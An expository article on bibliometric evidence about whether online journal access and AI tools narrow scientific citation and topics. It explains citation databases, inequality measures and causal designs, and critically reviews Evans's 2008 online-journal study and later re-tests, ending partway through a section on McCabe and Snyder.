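# Do Online Search and AI Tools Narrow the Focus of Science? The Bibliometric Evidence

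## How the breadth of science is measured

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, citations and the text of papers. Librarians once used it mainly to choose which journals to keep, but researchers now also use it to study how science changes. One long dispute in the field is whether the tools scientists use to find and produce work narrow the focus of science. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, raised the question for journals that moved online. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, raised it for artificial intelligence (AI). Other researchers have reached opposite conclusions from similar kinds of data. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, attribute the dispute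 over citations to a lack of clarity about how to measure inequality.

### What a citation database holds

Most of these studies start from a citation database, an index with one record for each publication. A record usually gives the title, authors, journal, year, document type and references, and often an abstract. Software matches each reference to the record of the cited work, and each match counts as one citation.

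Three databases recur in this literature: Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus, which charge for access, and OpenAlex, which is free and appeared in January 2022. In *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024) compared versions from 2023 and counted about 71 million records in Web of Science, 66 million in Scopus and 243 million in OpenAlex. Yet each contained roughly 1.8 to 2 billion references, partly because OpenAlex keeps a reference only if it also indexes the cited work. The two commercial databases also keep references to works they don't index, such as some books and reports, as entries without a linked record.

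How much this matters depends on the field. Culbert and colleagues cite an older analysis of the forerunner of Web of Science, in which around 90% of references in molecular biology and biochemistry were to journals in the index. The share was far lower in the arts and humanities, where scholars tend to cite books, as Larivière, Gingras and Archambault point out in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008). Critics have also long faulted Web of Science and Scopus for their thin coverage of work in languages other than English, according to *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024). Databases can also label the language of the same articles differently. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compares records that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. Chinese is the fifth most common language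 by the Web of Science labels, but OpenAlex labels only 394 of the articles as Chinese. A study limited to English papers may therefore include different papers depending on the database.

No database records what scientists read. A scientist may take an idea from a paper and never cite it, because they forget or because the journal limits space, so Kozlowski and colleagues reject the view that an uncited paper is useless. Citations also don't show why a paper was cited.

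Comparisons across years are also difficult because the databases keep adding journals, so a change in the totals may reflect wider coverage rather than a change in science. Some analysts therefore track only journals that the index has covered throughout the period. Recent papers have also had little time to collect citations, so analysts often count only citations that arrive within a fixed window after publication. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses windows of 12, 18 and 24 months and drops papers too recent to have a full one.

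### Three things called narrowing

Breadth of attention means how many different papers or journals authors cite and how evenly they spread their citations. Breadth of topics means the range of subjects a set of papers covers. Textual similarity means how closely passages in different papers match in wording or meaning. Writers on the subject use "narrowing" or "homogenisation" for a fall in either kind of breadth or a rise in textual similarity.

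The range of topics scientists study and the spread of their attention across the works they cite can change independently. If biologists who used to cite twenty different statistics manuals all begin to cite the same one, their attention narrows even though they study the same organisms and diseases as before. If half of them instead drop their old subjects for one fashionable virus, and each cites a different part of a large literature on it, topics narrow while attention may widen.

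Papers can come to share more words without their subjects becoming more alike, for example if publishers ask every author to add the same paragraphs on licensing and contributor roles. This is a practical problem for *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), which infers the diversity of topics from vocabulary. It treats each paper as a mix of words or technical terms and computes a distance between pairs of papers, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap. Stock paragraphs reduce this distance unless the analyst removes them.

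Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a paper contains anything new. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, note that authors can report a new finding in passages assembled from the existing literature, and that unusual phrasing does not always express a new idea.

### Four measures of spread

The simplest measure of attention is the number of distinct papers that receive at least one citation. This number cannot exceed the total number of citations. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, give the example of 1,000 papers and 500 citations, where at most half the papers can be cited. If authors write longer reference lists and the total passes 1,000, every paper could be cited, even if no author has become more adventurous in choosing what to cite.

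The count also ignores how the citations fall. Two of the other measures use shares. If paper $i$ receives $c_i$ citations out of a total of $C$, its share is $p_i = c_i / C$. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

$$H = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to gauge how far a few firms dominate a market, can also measure how concentrated citations are. It is the sum of the squares of all papers' citation shares. It equals 1 when one paper receives every citation and $1/N$ when $N$ papers receive equal numbers. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, and a paper without citations adds nothing to the sum.

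The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, compares every paper with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2n^2\bar{c}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of papers and $\bar{c}$ is the average number of citations per paper. The result is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper among many has them all. The analyst must decide whether $n$ includes uncited papers. Studies that track the later citations of a year's papers include them automatically, but studies that work backward from reference lists omit them unless someone adds them, since an uncited paper appears on no list.

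Shannon entropy comes from information theory:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one paper receives all the citations and $\log_2 N$ when $N$ papers share them equally. A paper with no citations contributes 0. Unlike the other two measures, entropy is higher when citations are spread more widely.

Five papers might receive ten citations in one year, split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and ten in a later year, split 4, 3, 3, 0 and 0.

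| Measure | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 3, 0, 0 | Change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct papers cited | 5 | 3 | narrowing |
| Herfindahl index | 0.40 | 0.34 | broadening |
| Gini, cited papers only | 0.40 | 0.07 | broadening |
| Gini, all five papers | 0.40 | 0.44 | slight narrowing |
| Shannon entropy (base 2) | 1.77 | 1.57 | narrowing |

The Herfindahl values are $0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.40$ and $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$. For the Gini coefficient of all five papers in the later year, the gaps between the two papers in each of the ten possible pairs add up to 22. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 44, and divides by $2 \times 25 \times 2 = 100$, so the coefficient is 0.44.

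Two papers are no longer cited, and the other three share the citations almost equally. The Herfindahl index falls, which indicates broadening, because it squares each share, and the leading paper's drop from 60% to 40% then outweighs the loss of two papers with one citation each. Entropy gives small shares more weight, so the loss of those two papers outweighs the leading paper's decline, and entropy falls, which indicates narrowing. The Gini coefficient falls if the two uncited papers are excluded and rises if they are included. An analyst could honestly report either a narrowing or a broadening from these ten citations, so a study's choice of measure deserves as much attention as its headline finding.

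All of these measures also depend on the size of the literature. If a literature doubles and authors spread their citations over it as evenly as before, the Herfindahl index halves. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues propose drawing samples with the same number of papers and citations from every year and computing the measures on those.

The Herfindahl index and entropy can measure the spread of topics as well as of attention, depending on what the shares in the formula represent. The shares can be each subject's portion of a set of papers, or each field's portion of a paper's citations, as in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*.

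### Texts as points in space

Topics, unlike papers, have no natural unit to count. One solution is to give every paper subject labels and count those, but the result depends on how finely the labels divide the subject. Many recent studies instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts in a space where similar texts lie close together. Hao and colleagues, and Doron-Arad and Mossel, both use 768 numbers for each text. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these fix a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where a computer can calculate the distances between texts.

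A language model produces the numbers. Its developers train it on a large body of text until it places passages with related content near one another, even when they share few words. For example, it should place a passage about heart attacks close to one about myocardial infarction. The useful information is in the distances and angles between the lists of numbers, since a single number usually has no meaning a person could name.

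A common way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

When each point represents a whole paper, the spread of the points measures breadth of topics. Hao and colleagues use one such measure, "knowledge extent", which is the largest distance from the centre of a sample to any paper in it. The same technique measures textual similarity when the points represent short passages.

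A passage is more likely to have a close match in a larger pool of earlier papers, so Doron-Arad and Mossel compare every paper with a pool of fixed size. The choice of model also affects the measured distances. Hao and colleagues use a model trained partly on citation data, so distances in its space probably depend partly on who cites whom, as well as on what the papers are about.

### Comparisons and what they say about cause

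Learning anything about a tool from these measures requires comparing two values. Klebel and Traag complain in *Introduction to causality in science studies* that many publications in the field make causal claims without suitable methods. The studies of online journals and AI tools use three kinds of comparison.

Trend analysis tracks one measure over time for a whole field or database. It can show that attention or topics have narrowed, but it is weak evidence about why, because many other things change in the same years, including the number of papers, the length of reference lists, the countries that publish most, and the coverage of the index. A sudden change just after a tool appears is stronger evidence of the tool's effect than a slow drift, though another event that year could have caused it.

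Other studies compare users of a tool with non-users at one time, so influences that affect everybody in that year don't distort the comparison. Selection still can, because the two groups may have differed before anyone took up the tool. Scientists who adopt AI, for example, may already work in fields with plentiful data or in richer laboratories. Matching users with similar non-users helps only with traits the analyst can observe.

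The remaining approach looks at the same journal or author before and after a change. Lasting traits, such as an author's habit of citing widely, are present on both sides and cancel out. Events that happen to coincide with the change do not, and a comparison group that never made the change can help with those. This is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design of its kind. The estimate is

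$$(\bar{Y}_{\text{adopters, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{adopters, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{others, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{others, before}})$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average on some measure. Suppose that authors who take up a search tool cite 40 different journals a year beforehand and 46 afterwards, while authors who do without it go from 30 to 33. A comparison of the two groups at the end gives a gap of 13, of which 10 was there from the start. Looking only at the adopters gives a rise of 6. Difference-in-differences gives 6 − 3 = 3.

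The figure of 3 is the effect of the tool only under certain assumptions, which *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out. The main assumption, parallel trends, is that without the tool the adopters' average would have changed by as much as that of the others. This can hold even if adopters have always cited more widely than the others, but it can fail if authors take up the tool because they are moving into a new field, since their citing would have changed anyway. Analysts often check that the two groups moved together before the change, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence. The design also requires that adopters did not change their behaviour in anticipation, and that the tool did not affect the comparison group. This last requirement is doubtful in science, where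 non-users read and cite what users publish.

Journals and authors rarely all adopt a new technology in the same year, so the standard regression compares later adopters partly with units that have already adopted. Roth and colleagues explain that if the effect differs between units or grows over time, the estimate can even have the opposite sign to every individual effect. Newer methods compare adopters only with units that have not yet adopted.

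The date when a researcher adopted an AI tool may be a guess. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) follows 168,553 authors of preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. It uses a text detector to estimate when each author began to write with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that can write, summarise and answer questions. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) objects to dating adoption by the first month in which a detector flags an abstract. That month must contain a paper, while the months before it contain no flagged papers and so are disproportionately months with few papers or none. Output will then appear to rise at adoption even if the tool has no effect.

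Even a flawless comparison of individual authors can fail to show that a group's reading has narrowed. For example, three authors might each cite two papers that nobody else cites, for a total of six. If each then adopts a search tool that gives all three the same four papers to cite, every author cites twice as many papers as before, but the number of different papers cited by the group falls from six to four.

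## Journals go online: the 2008 finding

Publishers began posting full-text articles on the web in about 1995 and added older and older issues over the next decade. Many people expected scientists to read and cite more widely as a result. A 2001 report to the US president described a future in which anyone with a connected device could search all of human knowledge. Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, objected that this vision left out how people use the search tools. The university's press release, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), traces Evans's project to a lecture on industry money in research, where a student asked how the internet had shaped science. Evans had no ready answer and found that earlier work dealt mostly with how much faster and more broadly scholars could search.

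Evans reported that as more journal issues came online, authors cited newer articles, and their citations were concentrated on fewer articles and journals. Access to thousands of journals could instead have spread citations more widely, by leading authors from the core journals of their field to scattered papers that suited their own work better.

### The data and the comparison

Evans took citations from the Thomson Scientific indexes behind Web of Science, which then covered more than 50 million articles published since 1945 in the 6,000 most highly cited journals. Nearly all of these journals have one to three subject codes, such as "ornithology" or "condensed matter physics", from a list of about 300, so he could study subfields as well as single journals.

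Evans took his information on what was online from *Fulltext Sources Online*, a directory that Information Today had published twice a year since 1998. It lists the commercial archives that carry each journal, shows whether the journal is free on its own website, and gives the number of back issues available. Evans matched the two sources by the journals' standard serial numbers. The matched data covered 26,002,796 articles in journals that came online by 2006 and another 8,090,813 articles that cited them. Together, these make up the 34 million in the headlines.

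In *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, McCabe and Snyder (2015) collected online dates by hand for 100 economics and business journals and examined the directory. They found that it lacks the years 1995 to 1998, gets some dates wrong and leaves out important channels, including JSTOR, a large archive of back issues. Evans's data may therefore count some journals as print-only in years when many scholars could already read them online. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they would not create a narrowing by themselves. But the errors from leaving out JSTOR are not random, because JSTOR tends to carry the leading journals.

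For each journal and year, Evans calculated the average age of the citations, the number of distinct articles cited and the Herfindahl index of the citations. For each subfield, he also counted the distinct journals cited. He then tested whether these figures changed with the depth of the online archive, meaning the number of years of issues available online. He used the previous year's depth, since the citing authors were presumably writing then, and entered commercial and free access as separate variables. Most of the analysis covers citations to articles from the preceding 20 years, so it runs from 1965 to 2005.

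Evans used fixed effects, regression terms that normally give each journal its own baseline, to compare each journal only with itself as its archive grew. He did the same for subfields.

The models also allow for several other reasons why citing might change. Each includes a yearly trend, the average length of the citing articles and the average number of references in them. The model for citation age adds the age of the words in article titles, since authors may cite recent work simply because their subject is new. Evans gave distinctive words more weight. For word $i$ in title $j$, the weight is

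$$(1 + \ln tf_{ij}) \times \ln\frac{N}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{ij}$ is the number of times the word appears in the title, $N$ is the number of articles that year and $df_i$ is the number of those articles whose titles contain it. In a year with a million articles, a word that appears once in each of 100 titles gets a weight of 9.2, one in 100,000 titles gets 2.3, and one in every title gets 0. "MicroRNA" thus counts for a lot and "the" for nothing. Titles with older words did go with older references, as one would expect.

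The yearly trend is a limited control because it rises steadily and is the same for every journal. McCabe and Snyder argue that such a model is unlikely to capture how citations to different journals change over time. The online archives all appeared at the end of a forty-year period, and a journal that only posts its new issues still gains a year of online depth every year. If the number of cited articles grew quickly in the 1970s and slowly after 1995, for reasons unrelated to the internet, a steady trend would predict too many cited articles in the later years, and the model could attribute the shortfall to online access.

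The data also include no journals that stayed in print only, which could have shown what would have happened without the move online. All 26 million articles come from journals that went online, so the comparison depends on when and to what extent each journal did so. McCabe and Snyder add that Evans did not compute robust standard errors, which matter because a journal's figures in successive years resemble each other. Treating those figures as independent usually makes the results look more precise than they are.

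### Newer citations

The average citation in the data went to an article 5.6 years old. Each extra year of issues online, both free and commercial, lowered this average by 0.088 years, or about a month. Evans gives the example of 15 more years online, which would lower it by 1.3 years, to about 4.3. The models for subfields showed the same pattern with less precision.

Journals put many of their issues from the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s online in 2004 and 2005, so old articles had never been easier to get. The 2008 finding is the opposite of what one might expect from that change.

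Luis Amaral, a physicist at Northwestern University whose own findings disagreed with Evans's, suggested a simpler explanation in Jennifer Couzin's news story for the same issue of *Science* (2008). If a journal takes a year to publish a paper written in 2007, the paper is dated 2008 and its references look a year older than they were when the author wrote it. Faster publication would make citations look younger even if nobody changed what they read. Evans disputed that this had affected his results, pointing out that publication was still slow in fields such as economics.

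### Fewer distinct articles

The paper's best-known figure is a 14% drop in the number of distinct articles cited from a journal for each additional year of issues it offered free online. News reports often left out the word "free". Couzin's story, for example, gives the 14% as the effect of any additional year of back issues online.

The press release introduced a bigger misunderstanding when it said that scholars were citing fewer papers in their own work. Evans measured how many different papers scholars cited collectively. He did not find that reference lists had become shorter, and his models hold the number of references constant. If 100 authors each cite 30 papers, they make 3,000 citations, which might cover 2,000 different papers in one year and 1,500 in another. As Couzin's story explains, a journal could receive as many citations as before, but to fewer of its articles.

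The number of distinct articles cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, as the literature grew and the indexes covered more of it. Evans claims that it would have risen further if the journals had not gone online. Gingras, Larivière and Archambault objected in *Literature Citations in the Internet Era* (2009) that citations had been growing older and more dispersed, and Evans made the same argument in reply.

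Evans shows the size of the effect with a hypothetical journal that has about 600 articles cited in a year, close to the average of 632. With five more years of issues online, both free and commercial, the model predicts that the number would fall to 200. The model multiplies the count by the same ratio $r$ for every added year, so

$$r^5 = \frac{200}{600}, \qquad r = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.80$$

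This is a loss of about 20% for each added year. Free access alone has a yearly ratio of 0.86, which would take 600 articles down to about 280 over five years. The rest of the fall must come from commercial access, at $0.80 / 0.86 \approx 0.93$, or about 7% a year.

| Outcome | Added years online | Predicted change | Change per added year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of citations | 15, free and commercial | 5.6 to about 4.3 years | −0.088 years |
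| Distinct articles cited, journal | 5, free and commercial | 600 to 200 | about −20% |
| Distinct articles cited, subfield | 5, free and commercial | 25,000 to 15,000 | about −10% |
| Distinct journals cited, subfield | 5, free and commercial | 19 to 16 | about −3% |
| Herfindahl index, journal | 10, commercial only | 0.088 to 0.105 | +0.0017 |

The fall to 200 is a prediction that goes well beyond the typical journal in the data. The average online depth was only 1.85 years, partly because the average includes the decades before anything was online. Some archives reached back more than 60 years, so an extra five years is within the range of the data. But the prediction assumes five extra years of both commercial and free access at once, and free access was less common. In 2003, about 1,000 journals had their 1999 issues in commercial archives and about 500 offered them free. A constant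 ratio also gives implausible results when extended far enough. With the 15 extra years that Evans uses for citation age, the same journal would go from 600 cited articles to 22.

#### The negative binomial model

The figures for distinct articles have a further problem, with the fixed effects. Evans estimated the other results with linear regression, but the number of cited articles is a count, which needs a different method. The simplest is the Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. If a journal were expected to have 600 cited articles, the standard deviation would be about 25, the square root of 600, so the actual number would usually be between 575 and 625. Real counts vary much more. The negative binomial model therefore adds a dispersion parameter, which lets the variance exceed the mean.

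In a conventional model with fixed effects, the expected count $\mu_{it}$ for journal $i$ in year $t$ would be

$$\ln \mu_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{it} + \text{controls}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the online depth and $\alpha_i$ is the journal's baseline. Each additional year of online depth multiplies the expected count by $e^{\beta}$. The baseline $\alpha_i$ absorbs all of a journal's permanent traits, such as its subject or prestige, so they cannot distort $\beta$.

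Evans used the fixed-effects negative binomial model that the economists Hausman, Hall and Griliches published in 1984, and he states that its fixed effects refer to the dispersion parameter. Each journal therefore gets its own dispersion, although one would expect it to get its own baseline. The manual for *xtnbreg*, a command in the statistics program Stata, describes the fixed effects in the same way and adds that they do not apply to the part of the model that contains the predictors.

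In *Beware of Software for Fixed Effects Negative Binomial Regression* (2012), the statistician Paul Allison argues that the 1984 method is not a true fixed-effects method because it does not control for traits that stay the same over time. He had made the same argument in a 2002 paper with Richard Waterman, and he cites Greene (2005) and Guimarães (2008) as reaching the same conclusion. A true fixed-effects model cannot estimate the effect of a trait that never changes, such as the country where a journal has its office, because the journal's baseline already absorbs it. The 1984 method does produce an estimate for such a trait, and often a statistically significant one. Allison recommends other methods, such as an ordinary negative binomial model with a separate indicator for every unit, which here would mean every journal.

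So the 14% figure and the fall from 600 to 200 may not come from comparing each journal only with itself, which is the main strength of Evans's design. If small journals, which have few articles to cite in any year, were also the most likely to open their archives, part of the estimated effect could reflect journal size. If large journals opened first, the true effect could be larger than 14%. The paper doesn't give enough information to tell. The results for citation age and the Herfindahl index don't have this problem, because they come from linear regressions.

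### More concentrated citations

Authors can cite fewer articles and still spread their citations more evenly, so Evans also measured concentration with the Herfindahl index. The index was 0.088 within the average journal, and the model predicts that it would rise by nearly 20%, to 0.105, if ten more years of issues went into commercial archives. An index of 0.088 is equivalent to citations split equally among about 11 articles, and 0.105 to a split among between 9 and 10.

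That is a modest change. The index ranged from 0.0000933 to 1, with a mean of 0.088 and a standard deviation of 0.195. Evans describes the values as approximately normally distributed, but about a third of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would lie below zero, and the index cannot be negative. More likely, most journals had very low values and a minority, probably with few citations of any kind, had very high ones. With samples this large, linear regression can still estimate an average effect, but that average may not describe what happened at a typical journal.

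Commercial access raised the concentration of citations in every case. Free access slightly lowered it within journals, but in subfields it slightly raised the concentration of citations on particular articles and substantially raised their concentration on the central journals. Evans concluded that online access changes how scientists find and use knowledge in the same way whatever its source. This fits most of his results, but not those for concentration within journals. The difference between free and commercial access there complicates the argument as a whole, because free access also had the larger estimated effect on the number of articles cited.

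Evans also repeated the analysis with windows from one year to 30 years. He found no sign that authors were citing recent work more widely while converging on the same old classics, a pattern the 20-year window might have hidden. A year of online availability was associated with a 9% drop in distinct articles cited when he counted only citations to the last year's articles, and a 7% drop with windows of 20 and 30 years. Concentration within subfields also rose most for the newest articles, by 1.5% per year of availability.

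The effect varied by discipline. According to the press release, the drop in distinct articles cited was largest in the life sciences and less noticeable in business and law, while the shift to citing newer work was greatest in the social sciences and humanities. In his January 2009 reply to critics, Evans said that the narrowing held in nearly all broad subfields and when he varied the years in the analysis. He added that many of these alternative models gave larger effects than the ones he published. This partly answers the worry about the yearly trend, but settling it would require models with more flexible trends.

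### From browsing to searching

Evans's explanation begins with how scholars find papers. Surveys and library records from before 2008 suggested that they browsed a few core journals to keep up, searched databases by topic, and followed links from one article to the works it cited. Searching was replacing browsing, especially among the most productive researchers.

Evans concludes that poor indexing was, surprisingly, one of the chief values of a print library. A reader with a bound volume has to turn past articles on other subjects to reach the one they want, and some of those articles turn out to be useful. Libraries shelve the volumes by date, so browsing them also leads readers to older work. A search engine instead returns a list of matches, often with the newest or most popular at the top.

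Links, by contrast, show readers what other authors thought worth citing. Evans argues that researchers treat those choices as a sign of quality and cite the same papers, which makes them still more visible to the next reader. Small, nearly random differences in quality can then grow into large differences in citations, as has also happened in experiments on popularity signals. He expects consensus to form faster as a result, and papers that miss the early attention to disappear. In the press release, he compared them to movies that are "dropped silently" if they "don't get watched the first weekend."

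None of this was observed directly, because the models relate the depth of an archive to later citations and contain no record of whether anyone searched, browsed or clicked on a link. Evans acknowledged this when he told Couzin that he had no "snapshots of people in their offices searching." Phil Davis, writing about the paper on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, distinguished more sharply than Evans between online access and the tools that came with it. He attributed the change in how scientists cite to the tools, which rank papers by relevance or by number of citations, rather than to access itself. If he is right, an archive with the same articles but another way of sorting them could have quite a different effect.

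Carol Tenopir and Donald King had surveyed thousands of scientists about their reading, and Tenopir told Couzin that their results showed the opposite of what Evans had found. The average scientist now read at least one article a year from each of 23 journals, compared with 13 in the late 1970s, and was reading older articles too. The librarian Bensman (2008), commenting on Couzin's story on a mailing list, said he would bet on the librarians over the sociologist, since JSTOR had given him easy access to old issues that used to fall apart on the photocopier. But this evidence doesn't necessarily contradict Evans, because a group's citations can narrow even while each member reads more widely.

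Evans acknowledges two limits of his study. Some journals had moved part of their references into online supplements, which the indexes did not cover, though he thought these references were unlikely to be older or more varied. The study also leaves out blogs and wikis, where scientists may have pointed to more diverse material.

### Whether narrow citing does harm

Some critics accepted the finding but questioned whether narrower citation was a problem. Michael Eisen, a biologist who helped found the Public Library of Science, told Couzin that authors had always wanted to focus their citations but that print had made this impossible. Davis also thought the literature might simply be working more efficiently. He quoted the historian Derek de Solla Price, who in 1965 was tempted to dismiss a large share of the world's journals as background noise.

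*Science* printed three letters on the question in January 2009. Wray (2009), in *Narrower Focus May Be More Efficient*, compared science with natural selection. Only a few papers influence later work, just as only a few offspring reproduce in some species. Wray suggested that the narrowing may be a good sign if authors now spend less time on papers that have little to do with their research, and saw nothing in Evans's data to show otherwise.

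Selection improves a literature if the better papers survive, but Evans worried that papers survive because other people have already cited them. He replied that there was no evidence that online journals gave researchers more proof or better judgment. He wrote that there was good evidence from economics, sociology and business that the most popular products take a disproportionate share of attention as markets grow, copies become cheap and buyers see more of what others choose. All of these changes happen when journals go online.

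Von Bartheld, Collin and Güntürkün (2009), in *To Each Citation, a Purpose*, objected to the inference that narrower citing leads to earlier consensus. An author may cite a paper to support a claim, refute one, give background or credit a method, and citation indexes do not record the reason. Authors who know the literature better may also choose more relevant papers, so fewer distinct citations could be an improvement. They pointed out that Evans did not know whether narrow citers were more likely than broad citers to agree with prevailing opinion, and suggested classifying citations by purpose to find out.

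Evans conceded that his study counts references without identifying their purpose. He doubted that classifying them would be enough, because authors mention many ideas without formally citing anyone, and he proposed analysing the statements inside articles instead. His example was a study of millions of statements about how molecules interact, which computers had extracted from thousands of papers. He said it showed that scepticism about whether science had settled such questions correctly was at least as likely to be right as confidence. That is a reason to distrust quick agreement in general, but it isn't evidence that online journals produced any, so the objection still stands on that point.

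The philosopher of science Hanne Andersen (2009) gave a more conditional answer in *A Cycle of Tradition and Innovation*, starting from Thomas Kuhn's view that science needs both convergent and divergent thinking. During what Kuhn called normal science, researchers work out the details of a theory they all accept, and a narrow focus helps them go deeper and keeps them from abandoning the theory too early. When results appear that the theory can't explain, a field needs people working on several alternatives at once, and narrow reading hinders this.

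Evans agreed about the second kind of period but was less sure about the first, normal science, because it also requires researchers to gather many scattered details. He cited an estimate that chemistry and biology journals had reported more than a billion molecular interactions in 25 years, far too many for any individual to find. If searches keep leading to the same recent papers, most of those details will go unused, even by people who accept the theory. He did not think scientists would go back to library shelves, but he hoped for computers that would extract claims from papers, compare them and reason about them. The tools of 2009 could only search, rank and summarise.

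## Later tests of the online-journal finding

Less than three months after Evans's paper appeared, Larivière and two colleagues in Montreal posted a study that reported the opposite trend. They used the same family of citation indexes as Evans but did not consider which journals were online. They measured how widely authors had spread their citations since 1900 and found that the spread was growing.

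### A century of citations

The study covers more than 27 million papers: 12.7 million in medicine, 11 million in the natural sciences and engineering, 2.5 million in the social sciences and 0.9 million in the humanities. For each year's papers, Larivière and colleagues counted the citations received within two years and within five years, leaving out first authors' citations to their own work. They then calculated the share of papers with at least one citation, the share of papers needed to account for 20%, 50% and 80% of all citations, and the Herfindahl index.

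| Discipline | 2005 papers cited within two years | 2002 papers uncited after five years | Share of 1990 papers with 80% of citations | Share of 2005 papers with 80% of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 60% | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Social sciences | 55% | 32% | 19% | 28% |

At the start of the twentieth century, only 10% to 20% of papers received a citation within two years. That share later grew, except in the humanities. About 7% of humanities papers from 2005 received 80% of the citations, and that 7% figure shows no clear trend over time.

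Citations in medicine and the natural sciences became more dispersed until the 1960s, more concentrated until about 1990, and more dispersed again after that. The last shift began about five years before publishers started putting full text on the web, so online journals can't have started it, though they may have sped it up or slowed it down.

The Herfindahl index also fell over the century, apart from the two world wars and a short period in the late 1980s. Larivière and colleagues recognised that this simply reflects the growing number of papers. To see how far growth distorts the other measures, Kim and colleagues simulated literatures that grew as fast as the real ones did between 1996 and 2014, but in which authors' preferences never changed. They divided papers into the top 1%, the next 9%, the next 20% and the bottom 70%, and made a paper in each group four times as likely to attract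 a citation as one in the group below. A top paper was therefore always 64 times as likely to be cited as a bottom one, yet the standard measures still showed inequality falling.

When Kim and colleagues corrected the real data for this distortion, most of the apparent fall in inequality since 1996 disappeared, and the distribution looked largely stable. Fewer papers now go uncited, but mainly because there are more citations in total, so this isn't good evidence that individual authors cite a wider range of papers.

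Evans had also reported that papers were citing more recent work. Gingras and the same two colleagues responded in a letter to *Science* with an analysis of 500 million references from 25 million papers. They found that the average and median ages of references fell after 1945 but had risen since the mid-1960s. In science and engineering, the median rose from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, and in medicine it rose from 4.5 to 5.5.

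They added that in fields where online access came earliest, such as nuclear physics and astrophysics, references got newer for some years in the 1990s and then older again from 2000 to 2007. They inferred that Evans had detected a temporary effect of newly available papers. Evans objected that fields differ in too many other ways for such a comparison to be valid. For example, the physical sciences had recently received less money and grown more slowly than biology, which makes older work relatively more important to them.

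### A rising trend and a negative effect

Evans did not dispute the long trend. He stressed in his reply that all his models controlled for the year and that he was comparing against journals that stayed in print. Larivière and colleagues conceded that they couldn't test his finding directly because their data don't cover online availability. They still argued that an effect that doesn't show up in the totals must be either marginal or an artefact.

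The number of different papers cited in a field can grow even if online access lowers it substantially. For example, if the number would grow by 10% a year with journals available only in print, and each added year of online access lowers it by 4%, it still grows by 5.6% a year (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056).

| Year | Papers cited if journals stay in print | Papers cited as journals go online | Shortfall |
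|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 10,560 | 440 |
| 2 | 12,100 | 11,151 | 949 |
| 3 | 13,310 | 11,776 | 1,534 |
| 4 | 14,641 | 12,435 | 2,206 |
| 5 | 16,105 | 13,132 | 2,973 |

The number of cited papers rises every year, the kind of trend Larivière and colleagues found. By the fifth year it is also 18% lower than it would have been in print, the kind of effect Evans estimated. Databases contain only the online column, so the print column has to be estimated with a statistical model.

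Both findings can hold only while growth in citing exceeds the loss. Evans's estimate for subfields implies a loss of about 10% for each added year of free and commercial access together. If a subfield's journals added a year of both kinds annually, citing in print would have had to grow by more than 11% a year for the total to keep rising. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) found that the number of articles published per year nearly tripled between 1990 and 2013. That is growth of only about 5% a year. This gap doesn't refute Evans, because reference lists also became longer and many journals offered only commercial access, for which he estimated a smaller loss. But his largest estimates are unlikely to have held across a whole field for long.

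Larivière and colleagues have the better evidence on whether science is narrowing over time. Up to 2007, authors as a group were not citing fewer or newer papers. Evans instead estimated whether online journals made citing narrower than it would otherwise have been. The Scholarly Kitchen observed in 2008 that theory could support either result, since popular papers attract further citations but easier searching can also lead authors to a wider range of papers.

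### The economists' re-test

McCabe and Snyder built a more careful model of how often articles would have been cited if they had been available only in print. They took the citations made between 1980 and 2005 to nearly 260,000 articles in their 100 economics and business journals. They grouped each journal's articles into volumes by year of publication and followed each volume's citations from year to year. Their Poisson model has a baseline for each volume, instead of one for each journal, to allow for journals that improve or decline over the decades. It estimates how citations change when the whole volume is online.

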